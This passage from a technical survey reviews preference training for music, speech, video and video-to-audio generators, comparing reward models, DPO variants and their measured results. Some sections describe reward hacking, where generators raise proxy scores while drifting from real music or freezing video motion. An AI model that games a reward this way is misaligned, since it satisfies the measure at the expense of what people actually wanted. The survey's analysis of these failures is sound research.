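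TangoFlux started far from the real recordings, so almost any step towards music would have helped it. Stable Audio Open started much closer, but it moved away from real music as its score rose. The distances are rough, however, because they come from only 30 clips.

### Retraining on the top-scored clips

The third application changes the generator itself. In expert iteration, a model generates many outputs, keeps the best and trains on them. The team had FluxAudio-S, a generator with 120 million parameters, make 900 clips for 100 prompts. They kept the 90 clips with the highest TuneJury scores and trained the generator on these alone, at three learning rates:

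| Learning rate | TuneJury score | MAD | CLAPScore | Prompts with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.262 | 1.758 | 0.092 | – |
| 0.000001 | −0.096 | 2.051 | 0.111 | 67 of 100 |
| 0.000005 | 0.107 | 2.041 | 0.120 | 73 of 100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.154 | 2.427 | 0.116 | 75 of 100 |

Higher learning rates raised the score more, but every rate moved the music away from real recordings. The middle rate was the best compromise because it raised the score more than twice as much as the lowest rate, with the same drift. Doubling the rate again added only 0.047 to the score but more than doubled the drift. The CLAPScore rose slightly at every rate, so the music stayed connected to the prompts.

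Kim and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and attribute the drift to the objective, because TuneJury scores clips one at a time and has no term for staying close to real music. It is at least as plausible that the drift came from training too long on too few synthetic clips, which could happen whatever the reward. With 5,000 training steps and 16 clips per step, the generator went through each of the 90 clips almost 900 times. A run on 90 randomly chosen clips would separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't include one. The team also measured the scores on the same 100 prompts that produced the training clips, so the gains may be smaller on new prompts.

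Repeating the procedure made the results worse. At the lowest learning rate, the score fell from −0.096 after one round to −0.222 after two and −0.427 after three, below its starting value. MAD rose to 2.74. The score keeps rising in reward hacking, so this collapse looks more like the effect of a model learning repeatedly from its own narrow output.

The team counts the conflict between score and distance as evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference, since random noise wouldn't produce it. This argument is weak because a score that tracked some irrelevant feature of the sound would produce the same conflict.

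### Singing in the instrumental music

Members of the same team then used TuneJury to train a generator for an instrumental music competition. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they attached a TuneJury score to each of about 535,000 ten-second clips of real music and gave the generator this score as an input alongside the text. Users of the trained generator can request a high score just as they can request a piano.

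The team used a separation program to remove the vocals from the training clips, but at first they scored the original recordings, with the singing still in them. The generator learned to add voice-like sounds to its instrumental music, and its Fréchet distance from real instrumental recordings was 0.515. The distance fell to 0.337 when the team scored the versions without vocals instead.

The original TuneJury paper suggests why singing is linked to high scores. Music Arena clips from requests with lyrics scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.54 for the others. Many of the clips with lyrics came from Suno and Udio, two popular commercial generators. TuneJury may therefore have learned to associate singing with high scores because the generators that people liked best were also the ones that could produce singing.

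Expert iteration brought the largest gain in this project too. The average TuneJury score rose from 0.03 to 0.52, and this time the Fréchet distance fell, from 0.468 to 0.432. Kim and colleagues chose 64 generated clips by both CLAPScore and TuneJury score, and mixed them with the 535,000 real clips for most of the training. The lower Fréchet distance fits the idea that the earlier drift came partly from training on 90 synthetic clips alone, although the two experiments also used different metrics and training lengths. A final round of CLAP-ranked preference optimization, the method from TangoFlux, made no measurable difference. The generator still sometimes produced traces of a voice, so the team ran every finished clip through the vocal-removal program three times.

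## Speech synthesis: intelligibility, emotion and expert judgement

Unlike a tune, generated speech can be checked for correctness, because it has to match a particular text. A speech generator takes that text, and often a few seconds of a voice to imitate, and produces a recording. A transcription program can turn the recording back into text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words in the original text. For Chinese and Korean, researchers usually count characters instead.

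The word error rate doesn't reflect odd pauses, the wrong emotion or a flat pitch, and programs judge such qualities poorly. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested automatic measures on 1,000 pairs of synthetic clips for which listeners had agreed on the more natural one. Listeners had chosen the clip with the lower word error rate in only 57.9% of pairs. UTMOS, a program that predicts listeners' ratings, was right in 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The team had removed pairs whose error rates differed by 12 points or more, so these figures apply to clips that are about equally intelligible.

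### Preference pairs from a transcription program

Error rates are easy to compute, so developers can make preference pairs without human listeners. The Chinese retailer JD.com does this for its speech generator *JoyVoice* (2025) and calls the method acoustic preference optimization. The generator produces several versions of a sentence as audio tokens, and a transcription program checks each one for errors. The team then pairs each error-free version with each version that has at least one error, and trains the generator on the pairs with ordinary DPO.

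Suppose the generator reads a sentence of 50 characters five times:

| Sample | Wrong characters | Error rate | Delivery | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | Lively | Preferred |
| B | 0 | 0% | Monotone | Preferred |
| C | 1 | 2% | Lively | Rejected |
| D | 3 | 6% | Lively | Rejected |
| E | 10 | 20% | Monotone | Rejected |

Pairing each of the two preferred samples, A and B, with each of the three rejected ones, C, D and E, makes six pairs. No pair compares A with B, so the model never learns that the lively reading is better. It does learn to prefer B to C because of one wrong character, which many listeners would forgive and which may be the transcription program's mistake. If all five samples were free of errors, the sentence would produce no pairs.

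The published results of this training are for a two-stage version of the generator. Its character error rate on a standard Chinese test fell from 1.13% to 0.73%, a reduction of 35%, although the paper states 48.4%. Its English word error rate fell from 1.75% to 1.45%. Recordings of real people score 1.26% and 2.14% on the same tests, so the generator was already easier to transcribe than a human speaker before preference training, and lowering its error rate further doesn't necessarily make it sound more human.

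### Fewer errors, flatter speech

Optimizing a speech generator's error rate can badly damage its prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech). In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Korean speech generator on 18 hours of one call-centre employee's speech. They then trained it with GRPO on 1.6 million texts, using a reward that combined the character error rate with a likelihood score from the speech recogniser Whisper. In a separate experiment, they used DPO on human choices, with 200 new pairs in each of three rounds. Listeners then compared how natural the clips' pitch and flow sounded.

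| Training | Character error rate | Elo rating from listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO, transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with added reward for speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO on human choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO on human choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO on human choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO removed about a quarter of the errors, or seven wrong characters per thousand. But an Elo gap of 396 points means listeners would choose the starting model in about 91% of direct comparisons. The trained model's pitch also varied less. Nothing in the reward favours varied pitch, and an even delivery may be easier to transcribe. Adding a reward for similarity to the speaker's voice didn't solve the problem, because the model then often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

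The evidence for the human labels is weaker. All three DPO models scored far above the GRPO model, but only the second scored above the starting model, by 40 points. The 596 votes covered nine systems, with about 130 comparisons per system, so each rating has a margin of error of roughly 60 points. Shin and colleagues applied DPO to the starting model, which had not lost any prosodic variation. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that human choices can restore variation lost through GRPO, although they write that DPO restores it. *EmphTTS* (2026) keeps GRPO and adds a reward for emphasis to prevent this loss.

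### SpeechJudge and the value of human choices

*SpeechJudge* has far more human judgements. Over two months, 69 annotators compared 99,000 pairs of clips from six generators, in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. At least two people judged each pair, and a third joined if the first two disagreed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the market value of this work at about $70,000, or roughly 28 cents per judgement.

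Two annotators gave the same answer 50.7% of the time when "tie" was an option and 69.0% of the time on pairs with a clear preference. The second figure is similar to those for ImageReward and InstructGPT. For ordinary speech, agreement was 74% in Chinese but 62% in English. Most annotators were native Mandarin speakers, so the English labels are noisier and mainly reflect the preferences of second-language listeners. The clips are also read sentences rather than conversation. For conversational speech, *GSRM* (2026) collected human scores for separate aspects of naturalness and for overall human-likeness.

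The team used the choices to train a judge, starting from the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni. The judge writes a short analysis of both clips and then scores them. It first learned to imitate 25,000 analyses by Gemini 2.5 Flash whose verdicts matched the annotators' choices. The team then used GRPO to train it on the 17,000 pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly, with a reward of 1 for matching the human choice and −1 otherwise.

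| Judge | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 72.7% |
| *SpeechJudge* judge | 77.2% |
| *SpeechJudge* judge, majority of ten answers | 79.4% |

All annotators had agreed on these test pairs, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably lower. The judge also has a bias similar to the error rate's, sometimes rating a clean but robotic clip above a livelier one with slight background noise, or a flawless flat reading above an expressive one with a small slip. When it compared real recordings with copies made by a commercial voice-cloning system, it chose the real recording only 62.4% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model was at chance (50.4%).

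Zhang and colleagues then trained a new generator in four ways. Speech researchers compared each trained version with the starting model on a five-point scale, where +1 means slightly more natural and +2 means much more natural.

| Source of preferences | Training | Gain in naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs made for intelligibility | DPO | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| Human choices from *SpeechJudge* | DPO | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
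| The intelligibility pairs, relabelled by the judge | DPO | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| The judge, scoring new clips | Online DPO | 0.25 ± 0.09 |

Training for intelligibility made this generator sound more natural, the opposite of the Korean result. One likely reason is that it started with a much higher error rate, averaging 11.7% on a set of mostly difficult tests, and errors sound unnatural. It also trained on a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO kept optimizing the Korean model's fresh output against the transcription reward. Error rate and naturalness may therefore conflict mainly when a generator is already accurate and training keeps pushing the error rate down.

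Human choices did no better than the intelligibility pairs in this test. All four gains are small and their margins overlap, so the test isn't enough to rank the sources.

### Expert speech as the preferred answer

Another way to avoid using listeners is to assume that a better speaker's version is always preferable. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this assumption. The "experts" were sources of speech, not human judges. One was LibriTTS, a public collection of audiobook recordings, and the other was Qwen3-TTS, a generator with 1.7 billion parameters. For each of about 36,000 sentences, the expert's version was the preferred answer and the student generator's own version was the rejected one. Nobody listened to the pairs to choose the better version, whereas referees had done so in the comparison of two sizes of VoiceCraft.

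The students were CosyVoice, with 300 million parameters, and GPT-SoVITS. Both generate speech tokens, so the team could use preference methods designed for text. They compared four, all of which use the implicit reward from DPO:

u(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

| Method | Loss for preferred clip w and rejected clip l |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(u(w) − u(l)) |
| Weighted preference optimization (WPO) | The DPO loss, with more weight on pairs that the current policy finds probable |
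| Anchored preference optimization (APO-zero) | 1 − σ(u(w)) + σ(u(l)) |
| Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) | −log σ(u(w)) − ½ log σ(−u(w)) − ½ log σ(−u(l)) |

WPO shares DPO's drawback of rewarding only the gap between the two clips. The DPO loss is 0.13 when u is +1 for the preferred clip and −1 for the rejected one, and it is still 0.13 if both values fall by 2, to −1 and −3. The same change raises the APO-zero loss from 0.54 to 0.78, because APO-zero rewards raising the preferred clip's own probability. NCA also rewards this, but only until u for the preferred clip reaches log 2, or about 0.69.

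The next table shows CosyVoice's word error rates on two English test sets, with β at 0.1:

| Method | Recordings, LibriTTS | Recordings, Seed-TTS | Qwen3-TTS, LibriTTS | Qwen3-TTS, Seed-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87% | 4.27% | 3.87% | 4.27% |
| DPO | 4.59% | 6.33% | 3.27% | 2.60% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 6.58% | 3.22% | 3.29% |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.70% | 3.32% | 2.65% |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.74% | 3.62% | 3.24% |

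With every method, training on synthetic speech worked better than training on human recordings. DPO and WPO on human recordings made the student model's speech less intelligible than before training. GPT-SoVITS showed a similar pattern on LibriTTS. DPO on recordings raised its error rate from 9.50% to 18.12%, while training on speech from Qwen3-TTS lowered it to between 6.7% and 7.6%, depending on the method. On the Seed-TTS set, however, only one of the four methods improved GPT-SoVITS when it was trained on Qwen3-TTS speech.

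One reason is that the student never receives the original recording. The team first converts it into the student's own speech tokens, which removes most of the recordings' advantage in intelligibility. Speech from Qwen3-TTS keeps its advantage, with an error rate of 2.9% after conversion compared with 4.2% for the student. The recordings were also harder for CosyVoice to predict than the synthetic speech, so they were probably further from anything it could already produce.

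The choice of β strongly affected some methods. With recordings as the expert and β at 0.01, DPO's error rate rose to 29.8% on LibriTTS and 63.0% on Seed-TTS, while APO-zero and NCA stayed below 4% on both.

The results with Qwen3-TTS contradict the idea that DPO fails because the preferred clips become less probable. DPO made each token of the expert's speech about 27% less probable on average, but the student still became more intelligible. For GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made the recordings more probable, but the error rate on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. Developers therefore can't tell from these probabilities alone whether training is working.

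Vu and colleagues also tried a more gradual method called Bridge. In its first phase, the preferred clip begins with the expert's tokens and the student completes it. For CosyVoice, the expert supplied 60% of the tokens when recordings served as the expert and 80% when Qwen3-TTS did. The second phase uses the expert's full version as the preferred clip and new output from the student as the rejected one. With recordings, Bridge reduced the damage from DPO, but the error rate still rose from 3.87% to 4.26%.

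With Qwen3-TTS, Bridge was worse than ordinary DPO training. On a shared set of 1,000 sentences, the first phase lowered the error rate from 3.91% to 3.19%, and the second raised it to 4.23%. The second phase may have taught the student to avoid its own improved speech, but several things changed between the phases, so the cause is uncertain.

The Bridge results for GPT-SoVITS with recordings need checking. For three of the four methods, the error rate, speaker similarity and predicted quality on LibriTTS are identical to those of the untrained model, although the Seed-TTS results differ. The team may have scored the wrong audio files.

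The study shows that human speech isn't automatically useful as the preferred answer, but it can't measure the value of human labels because it used none. A direct test would have listeners choose between the expert's and the student's versions, then compare training on their choices with training on the automatic labels. The study also had no listening test. Its quality predictor, NISQA, scores the untrained student (4.36) above the original recordings (4.07), so it is a poor guide to whether a student has learned to sound like a person. Training on the recordings may have improved the student's rhythm or emotion in ways that none of the metrics captured.

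### DPO for continuous speech

Some newer generators don't use a fixed codebook of speech tokens. DiTAR, an autoregressive diffusion model, generates speech as a series of continuous vectors. It produces each vector by diffusion, taking the earlier vectors into account. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models*, adapted Diffusion-DPO to this design. With e and e₀ again as the denoising errors of the policy and the reference model, now for a single vector, the loss is

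−log σ( B × [ average of (e₀ − e) over w − average of (e₀ − e) over l ] )

Each average covers all the vectors in one clip. Separate averages are necessary because two readings of the same text can have different lengths.

To make speech more expressive, the team generated 32 readings of each text and paired the readings with the most and least pitch variation. After 200 training steps, the measure of pitch variation rose from 14.2 to 29.2, more than the 26.6 obtained by picking the most varied of 64 readings from the original model. The word error rate fell from 5.17% to 3.73%, so more expressive speech can also be easier to transcribe.

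Listeners found the trained model more expressive in about 85% of comparisons. For naturalness, it won 5%, lost 13.5% and tied the rest, so it won only 27% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Pitch variation, like the error rate, is therefore a proxy that training can push too far. Training was also unstable, and the team had to stop it early to protect quality.

A second experiment used a speech recogniser to choose the reading that best matched the text. On difficult Chinese sentences, the character error rate fell from 8.37% to 6.32%, and listeners noticed little difference in naturalness. Training took 9,000 steps with a drift penalty eight times as strong.

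### Emotional preferences at every denoising step

Stepwise preference training, described earlier for images, can also teach a speech generator to express emotion. For *Emotion-Aligned Generation in Diffusion Text to Speech Models via Preference-Guided Optimization*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) developed emotion-aware stepwise preference optimization (EASPO), which makes a new pair at each denoising step it trains on. From the same noisy state, the generator proposes four slightly cleaner versions. A judge model scores how well each one fits the requested emotion, and the best and worst form a pair. Generation then continues from one of the four chosen at random. The loss for a step is

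(βₜ × [ρ(w) − ρ(l)] − [s(w) − s(l)])²

where ρ is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, s is the judge's score and βₜ is a weight for that step. If the scores are 0.62 and 0.50 and the weight is 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the log-ratios differ by 1.2. As with the listwise loss for images, the target is finite, and here its size depends on how clear the preference is.

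The judge is a version of CLAP trained on emotional speech. It learned its preferences from recordings with emotion labels rather than from listeners' votes, ranking a clip with the requested emotion above a clip with a different one. Twenty people also rated the results, giving EASPO 4.28 out of 5 for emotional expressiveness, compared with 3.79 for the best of four other systems, and 3.94 for naturalness, compared with 3.63.

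The listening test didn't include the same generator trained with Diffusion-DPO, so the evidence that stepwise labels work better comes from automatic metrics, mainly an emotion similarity of 99.15 compared with 97.85. That metric uses embeddings from emotion2vec. Linguists who listened to clips to check candidate metrics for *SpeechCritic* (2026) rejected similarity from a larger version of emotion2vec as unreliable for the language they were studying.

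### Leaving the audio tokens out

Spoken assistants add another complication, because they have to decide what to say as well as how to say it. StepFun's *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), with 130 billion parameters, answers spoken questions by alternating between 10 text tokens and 15 audio tokens. When the team applied DPO to all of them, the text and the speech sometimes stopped matching. The team suspected that DPO was damaging the model's ability to generate speech tokens, so it removed these tokens from the loss:

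−log σ( β Σ m(t) log(π(wₜ) / π₀(wₜ)) − β Σ m(t) log(π(lₜ) / π₀(lₜ)) )

Here wₜ and lₜ are the tokens at position t in the preferred and rejected answers, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. The mask m(t) is 1 for a text token and 0 for an audio token, so the comparison between the two answers depends only on how much training has changed the probability of their text. If training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer's text by 0.6 and that of its audio by 1.4, ordinary DPO counts an increase of 2.0 and the masked version counts 0.6.

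The audio tokens still serve as context for the text that follows, and their probabilities can change indirectly because all tokens share the same parameters. But if people preferred an answer for its warm tone of voice, the masked loss can only reward the answer's wording, not the audio tokens that produced the tone.

The paper gives no scores for training with and without the mask. The DPO model also has little influence on the released assistant, which is a weighted average of three models' parameters. The two supervised models have a weight of 5/11 each, and the DPO model has 1/11.

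## Text-to-video and sound for video

Judging a video means assessing both its individual frames and the motion across them. Every frame of a clip can be sharp, well lit and true to the prompt while a runner's legs pass through each other. If a viewer votes for another clip, the preference label doesn't record whether the reason was appearance, motion or the match with the prompt.

These qualities can conflict. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance rates several video generators from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. Its older model, Seedance 1.5, scored higher than OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro for aesthetics (3.19 to 2.82) but lower for motion (2.39 to 2.69). About 97% of the Seedance 1.5 clips scored at least 3 for aesthetics, but only 47% did for motion. An overall vote between the two generators would depend on which quality the voter cared about more.

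### Three questions about every pair

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected separate votes on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. Most of the team worked at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling. They used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts and arranged the clips in 182,000 pairs. Three professional annotators judged each pair, choosing the better clip or declaring a tie on each criterion, and a reviewer settled disagreements.

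Visual quality covers what a single frame can show, such as clarity and detail. Motion quality covers stability, physical plausibility and the amount of movement, so a nearly still clip should score badly on motion.

The team also built a test set of 26,500 pairs. Annotators judged about 37% of these pairs to be ties on prompt match, 47% on visual quality and 59% on motion. (These shares are inferred from the accuracy of a random scorer, which does best by always answering "tie".) A typical pair therefore provides the least information about motion.

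### A reward model that allows ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Liu and colleagues used an extended version in their reward model, VideoReward, which they built on a small vision-language model:

P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ × exp(r(B)))

The formula for the chance that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. (The paper's formula for A attaches θ to the wrong score, so its three probabilities don't add up to one.) The team set θ to 5. Two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. With a score gap of 1, the higher-scoring clip wins 35% of the time, loses 7% and ties 58%. With a gap of 3, it wins 80% of the time.

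Training on ties pulls the scores of similar clips together. With ties counted, accuracy on motion rose from 59.4% to 64.6%, while accuracy on pairs with a clear winner fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%. The final version reached 74.7% on motion pairs with a clear winner, compared with 61.0% for the best earlier model. With ties counted, it reached 66.0%, only 7 points better than always answering "tie".

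The same annotators had also rated each clip from 1 to 5, so the team could compare the two kinds of label directly. On clear motion pairs, a model trained on comparisons was right 73.5% of the time, and one trained on ratings was right 65.6% of the time. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers had preferred ratings for training image reward models, but they collected the two kinds of label under different instructions. The video test is less affected by this problem, although it consists of comparisons and so favours the model trained on them.

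VideoReward has two limitations. It scores visual and motion quality before it processes the prompt, so a beautiful clip of the wrong subject can get top scores for both. It also samples only two frames per second, so it can miss a limb that bends the wrong way for a tenth of a second.

### DPO for flow-matching video

Like the loss in TangoFlux, Flow-DPO replaces the noise errors in Diffusion-DPO with errors in the predicted flow direction. The conversion introduces a factor that turns out to be harmful. As in *Flow-GRPO*, t = 1 is pure noise, and the noise in a partly noisy clip is x_t + (1 − t)v. An error in the flow direction v therefore causes an error (1 − t) times as large in the noise, and the squared errors differ by (1 − t)². If e and e₀ are the squared flow errors of the policy and the reference model, the loss is

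−log σ( (β / 2) × (1 − t)² × [ (e₀(w) − e(w)) − (e₀(l) − e(l)) ] )

The factor (1 − t)² is 0.81 at t = 0.1 but 0.01 at t = 0.9, so the drift penalty is much weaker at high noise levels. Liu and colleagues removed the factor and kept β constant.

They tested both versions on an internal generator with a billion parameters. They relabelled the training pairs with the average of VideoReward's three scores, so human votes affected this stage only through VideoReward. The win rates against the original generator in the table also come from VideoReward, while the last column comes from VBench, a separate automatic benchmark.

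| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | – | – | 83.2 |
| Supervised, on preferred clips | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO with (1 − t)² | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO with constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.4 |

Only the version with constant β improved all three qualities. The size of the win rates mostly reflects how well training raised the score it was optimizing, since the total VBench score rose by just 0.2 points. Its component for following the prompt rose from 78.5 to 80.3, while its quality component fell from 84.4 to 84.2.

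Liu and colleagues report that human comparisons confirmed the improvement. They also warn that longer training severely degraded the generated videos, and that VideoReward can keep giving high scores to clips that people find much worse. To limit the degradation, they trained only a small set of added parameters, for one pass through the data.

### What the weights change

Separate scores let users decide how much each quality should count. Liu and colleagues do this without retraining the generator. A second reward model scores the unfinished, noisy video, and its gradient changes the flow direction at each step:

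v_new = v − s × t / (1 − t) × ∇r

Here r is the weighted sum of the three scores and s is the guidance strength. The table shows win rates against the unguided generator, again according to VideoReward.

| Weights (visual : motion : prompt) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 68.9% | 67.6% | 53.3% |
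| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

When prompt match had no weight, the guided clips won 93% of comparisons on motion but lost 73% on prompt match. The failed version of Flow-DPO produced almost the same pattern, even though its training labels gave all three qualities equal weight. Equal weights therefore don't guarantee that all three will improve equally, because some scores are easier to raise than others.

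Averaging scores across dimensions can also hide a loss in one of them. Suppose one clip scores 1.2 higher than another for appearance, 0.6 lower for motion and the same for prompt match. Its average is 0.2 higher, so it becomes the preferred clip, and the generator learns from its worse motion too. *VisionReward* (2024) avoids this by using only pairs in which the preferred clip is better on every dimension, but this removes many pairs with a real trade-off from the training data.

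### How newer generators use preferences

Many methods for video build their preference pairs with little or no human labelling, according to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026). *Avatar V* (2026) describes an exception, a generator that animates a person from a reference video. Its developers run a platform where more than 100 freelance annotators compare clips on how well they preserve the person's identity, how natural the expressions look and how well sound and picture match. The developers use these comparisons to train the reward models for DPO and GRPO. Annotators earn bonuses for agreeing with reviewers' audits, which discourages careless work but may also discourage honest disagreement.

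*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes an automatic preference stage in much more detail. The larger of its two models has 29 billion parameters and generates five-second clips with sound. For each of about 3,000 prompts, it makes 10 clips, which eight automatic scores then judge:

| What the scores judge | Scores and weights |
|---|---|
| Picture | HPSv3, an image preference model (1.5); VideoAlign, another name for VideoReward (1.0) |
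| Sound | CLAP (1.0); predicted audio aesthetics (0.5); transcription accuracy (0.5) |
| Picture and sound together | Lip movements (1.5); match between sound and picture (0.75); delay between them (0.5) |

The team compares each score with the group's average, then computes one advantage for the picture and another for the sound. Scores that cover picture and sound together count towards both advantages. A clip with clear speech but ugly images can therefore improve the model's sound without reinforcing the ugly images.

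The training step needs no probabilities. The team rescales each advantage to a number R between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average, and adds noise to the clip. The policy then predicts the clean clip, as does an older copy of itself. Leaving out a normalising factor and a small drift penalty, the loss is

R × (new − clip)² + (1 − R) × (2 × old − new − clip)²

Suppose a value in the clip is 1.0 and an update moves the prediction from 0.8 to 0.9. If R is 0.7, the loss falls from 0.040 to 0.034, so training moves the prediction towards the clip. If R is 0.3, the loss rises to 0.066, so training pushes the prediction away. Unlike *Flow-GRPO*, this method works with deterministic generation.

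Annotators compared the trained model with the supervised model but supplied no new labels for training. They watched two clips side by side, first without sound for questions about the picture and then with sound. On prompts with speech, they preferred the trained model's synchronization in 41% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 17%, and rated the rest as ties. With about 200 comparisons, this difference is well outside the margin of error. The word error rate also fell from 23.5% to 12.4%, but the transcription program that measured it was one of the eight rewards used in training.

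### Better scores from less movement

A frozen clip has no flicker, warping hands or physically impossible motion, so a generator can avoid many faults by producing less movement. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) tested how reward models respond to suppressed motion. VideoReward gave higher motion scores to clips with less motion, averaging −0.65 for genuine motion, −0.33 for partly suppressed motion and −0.13 for frozen clips. A clip with suppressed motion ranked first in 98% of cases. In a separate test, 25 people cast 500 votes and clearly rejected even mild suppression.

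VideoReward makes this mistake even though its annotators' guidelines treated stillness as a fault, possibly because real generators rarely produce completely frozen clips. The training pairs would then have had many examples of clumsy movement and few of no movement.

The weakness also affects training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) found that training on VideoAlign substantially reduced motion, even though VideoAlign includes a motion score. Adding HPSv3 raised the overall score but did not restore the motion. Adding a reward based on optical flow, which measures how far things move between frames, improved both. A model could still exploit a reward for displacement, for example by shaking the camera.

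Kandinsky's reward includes the same two models. Annotators found its motion more realistic after training, but none of their questions directly measured the amount of movement. The question on following the prompt did cover actions, so a clip missing a requested action should have lost on that question.

Viewers sometimes prefer videos with less movement. *PhyMotion* (2026) trained a generator with a reward for physically plausible human movement in 3D. Every outside metric improved except VBench's measure of the amount of motion, yet people gave the trained model the highest overall rating across 1,487 pairs. Human labels on motion alone could help distinguish calm, convincing movement from stillness. For *GenRM-Flow* (2026), 40 trained annotators compared clips from 10 generators on overall motion quality, leaving 84,597 pairs after filtering.

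The evidence that video generators raise appearance scores by making clips glossier is weaker. In the failed Flow-DPO run, VideoReward scored the new clips higher on appearance for 88% of VBench prompts, while VBench's own quality score fell from 84.4 to 81.5 and Liu and colleagues noticed visual artifacts. The appearance score was clearly misleading in that run, but these results don't show that the clips looked glossier.

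### V2A-DPO: easy pairs before hard ones

A video-to-audio model adds sound to a silent clip. The sound has to fit what is on screen and start at the right moment, and several soundtracks may be equally plausible. *V2A-DPO* (Chan, Gang and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models, MMAudio and Frieren, using Flow-DPO with a constant β.

People rated 10,000 generated soundtracks for 2,000 videos as good, medium or bad. A small network called AudioScore learned to predict these ratings from five automatic scores: the match with the video, the match with the text, the delay between sound and picture, general audio quality and speech quality. The model being trained then generated five soundtracks for each of 50,000 other videos. The one predicted most likely to be good became the winner, and the one predicted most likely to be bad became the loser. About 46,000 pairs remained after filtering.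 The final set also included 2,000 pairs judged by people, to cover aesthetic appeal.

Training starts with the easy pairs. The gap between two soundtracks is

½ × [ (G(w) − G(l)) + (B(l) − B(w)) ]

where G and B are the predicted probabilities of "good" and "bad". If the winner has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 and the loser 0.1 and 0.8, the gap is 0.79. Pairs above 0.7, which make up 81% of the data, belong to the first stage. The rest follow in the second stage, together with all the human pairs, which make up about a fifth of that stage.

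| MMAudio version | Distance from real audio | Audio quality | Match with video | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.60 | 17.40 | 33.22 | 0.44 s |
| Online reinforcement learning | 54.81 | 18.34 | 33.89 | 0.39 s |
| DPO, all pairs in one stage | 52.66 | 18.83 | 33.79 | 0.36 s |
| DPO, easy pairs first | 51.38 | 19.21 | 34.08 | 0.35 s |

Ordinary one-stage DPO accounts for 86% of the reduction in distance from real audio, so training in separate stages helped only a little. This distance is the most independent measure in the table, because the other three are among AudioScore's inputs.

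Raising β from 600 to 1,000 increased the distance to 82.36, far worse than before training. This is strange, because a higher β should keep the model closer to the original, and Chan and colleagues don't explain it. They also report no listening test and no run without the 2,000 human pairs, so it is unclear whether those pairs made the sound more appealing.

### HarmoniDPO: online, but without people

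In *HarmoniDPO* (Peng and Zhang, 2026), "online" training means only that the current model keeps generating new soundtracks for an automatic judge. The paper says the method adapts to human preferences "through real-time interaction during the generation process", but no people take part in this interaction, and the paper later states that the training loop uses no human-annotated preferences.

The model extends Tango 2 with information from the video. During preference training, it generates several soundtracks for each of 4,500 videos. The reward adds three normalised scores with equal weights: similarity between sound and video, CLAP similarity between sound and text, and predicted audio quality. Human judgement enters indirectly through the quality predictor, which Meta trained on people's ratings. The best and worst soundtracks form a pair, and the loss is

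−log σ( DPO margin − λ × (R(w) − R(l)) )

where R is the reward. This loss requires a larger margin when the rewards are further apart. If λ times the reward gap is 1, the loss starts at 1.31 instead of 0.69, and the margin has to reach 1 to bring it down to 0.69.

| Soundtracks per video | CLAPScore | Match with video | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.35 | 12.54 | 1.75 |
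| 2 | 29.35 | 12.33 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 30.54 | 12.95 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 31.75 | 13.27 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 32.15 | 13.15 | 1.65 |

With two soundtracks to choose from, the CLAPScore rose but the other two measures got slightly worse. With 8, all three measures improved, and going from 8 to 12 improved only the CLAPScore further. Because CLAP is part of the reward, a higher CLAPScore alone is weak evidence of better sound.

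Unlike AudioScore, the reward doesn't measure delay directly. The finished model detected the start of sounds more accurately than earlier systems (32.5% compared with 28.5% for the best of them), but the paper doesn't give this figure for the model before preference training.

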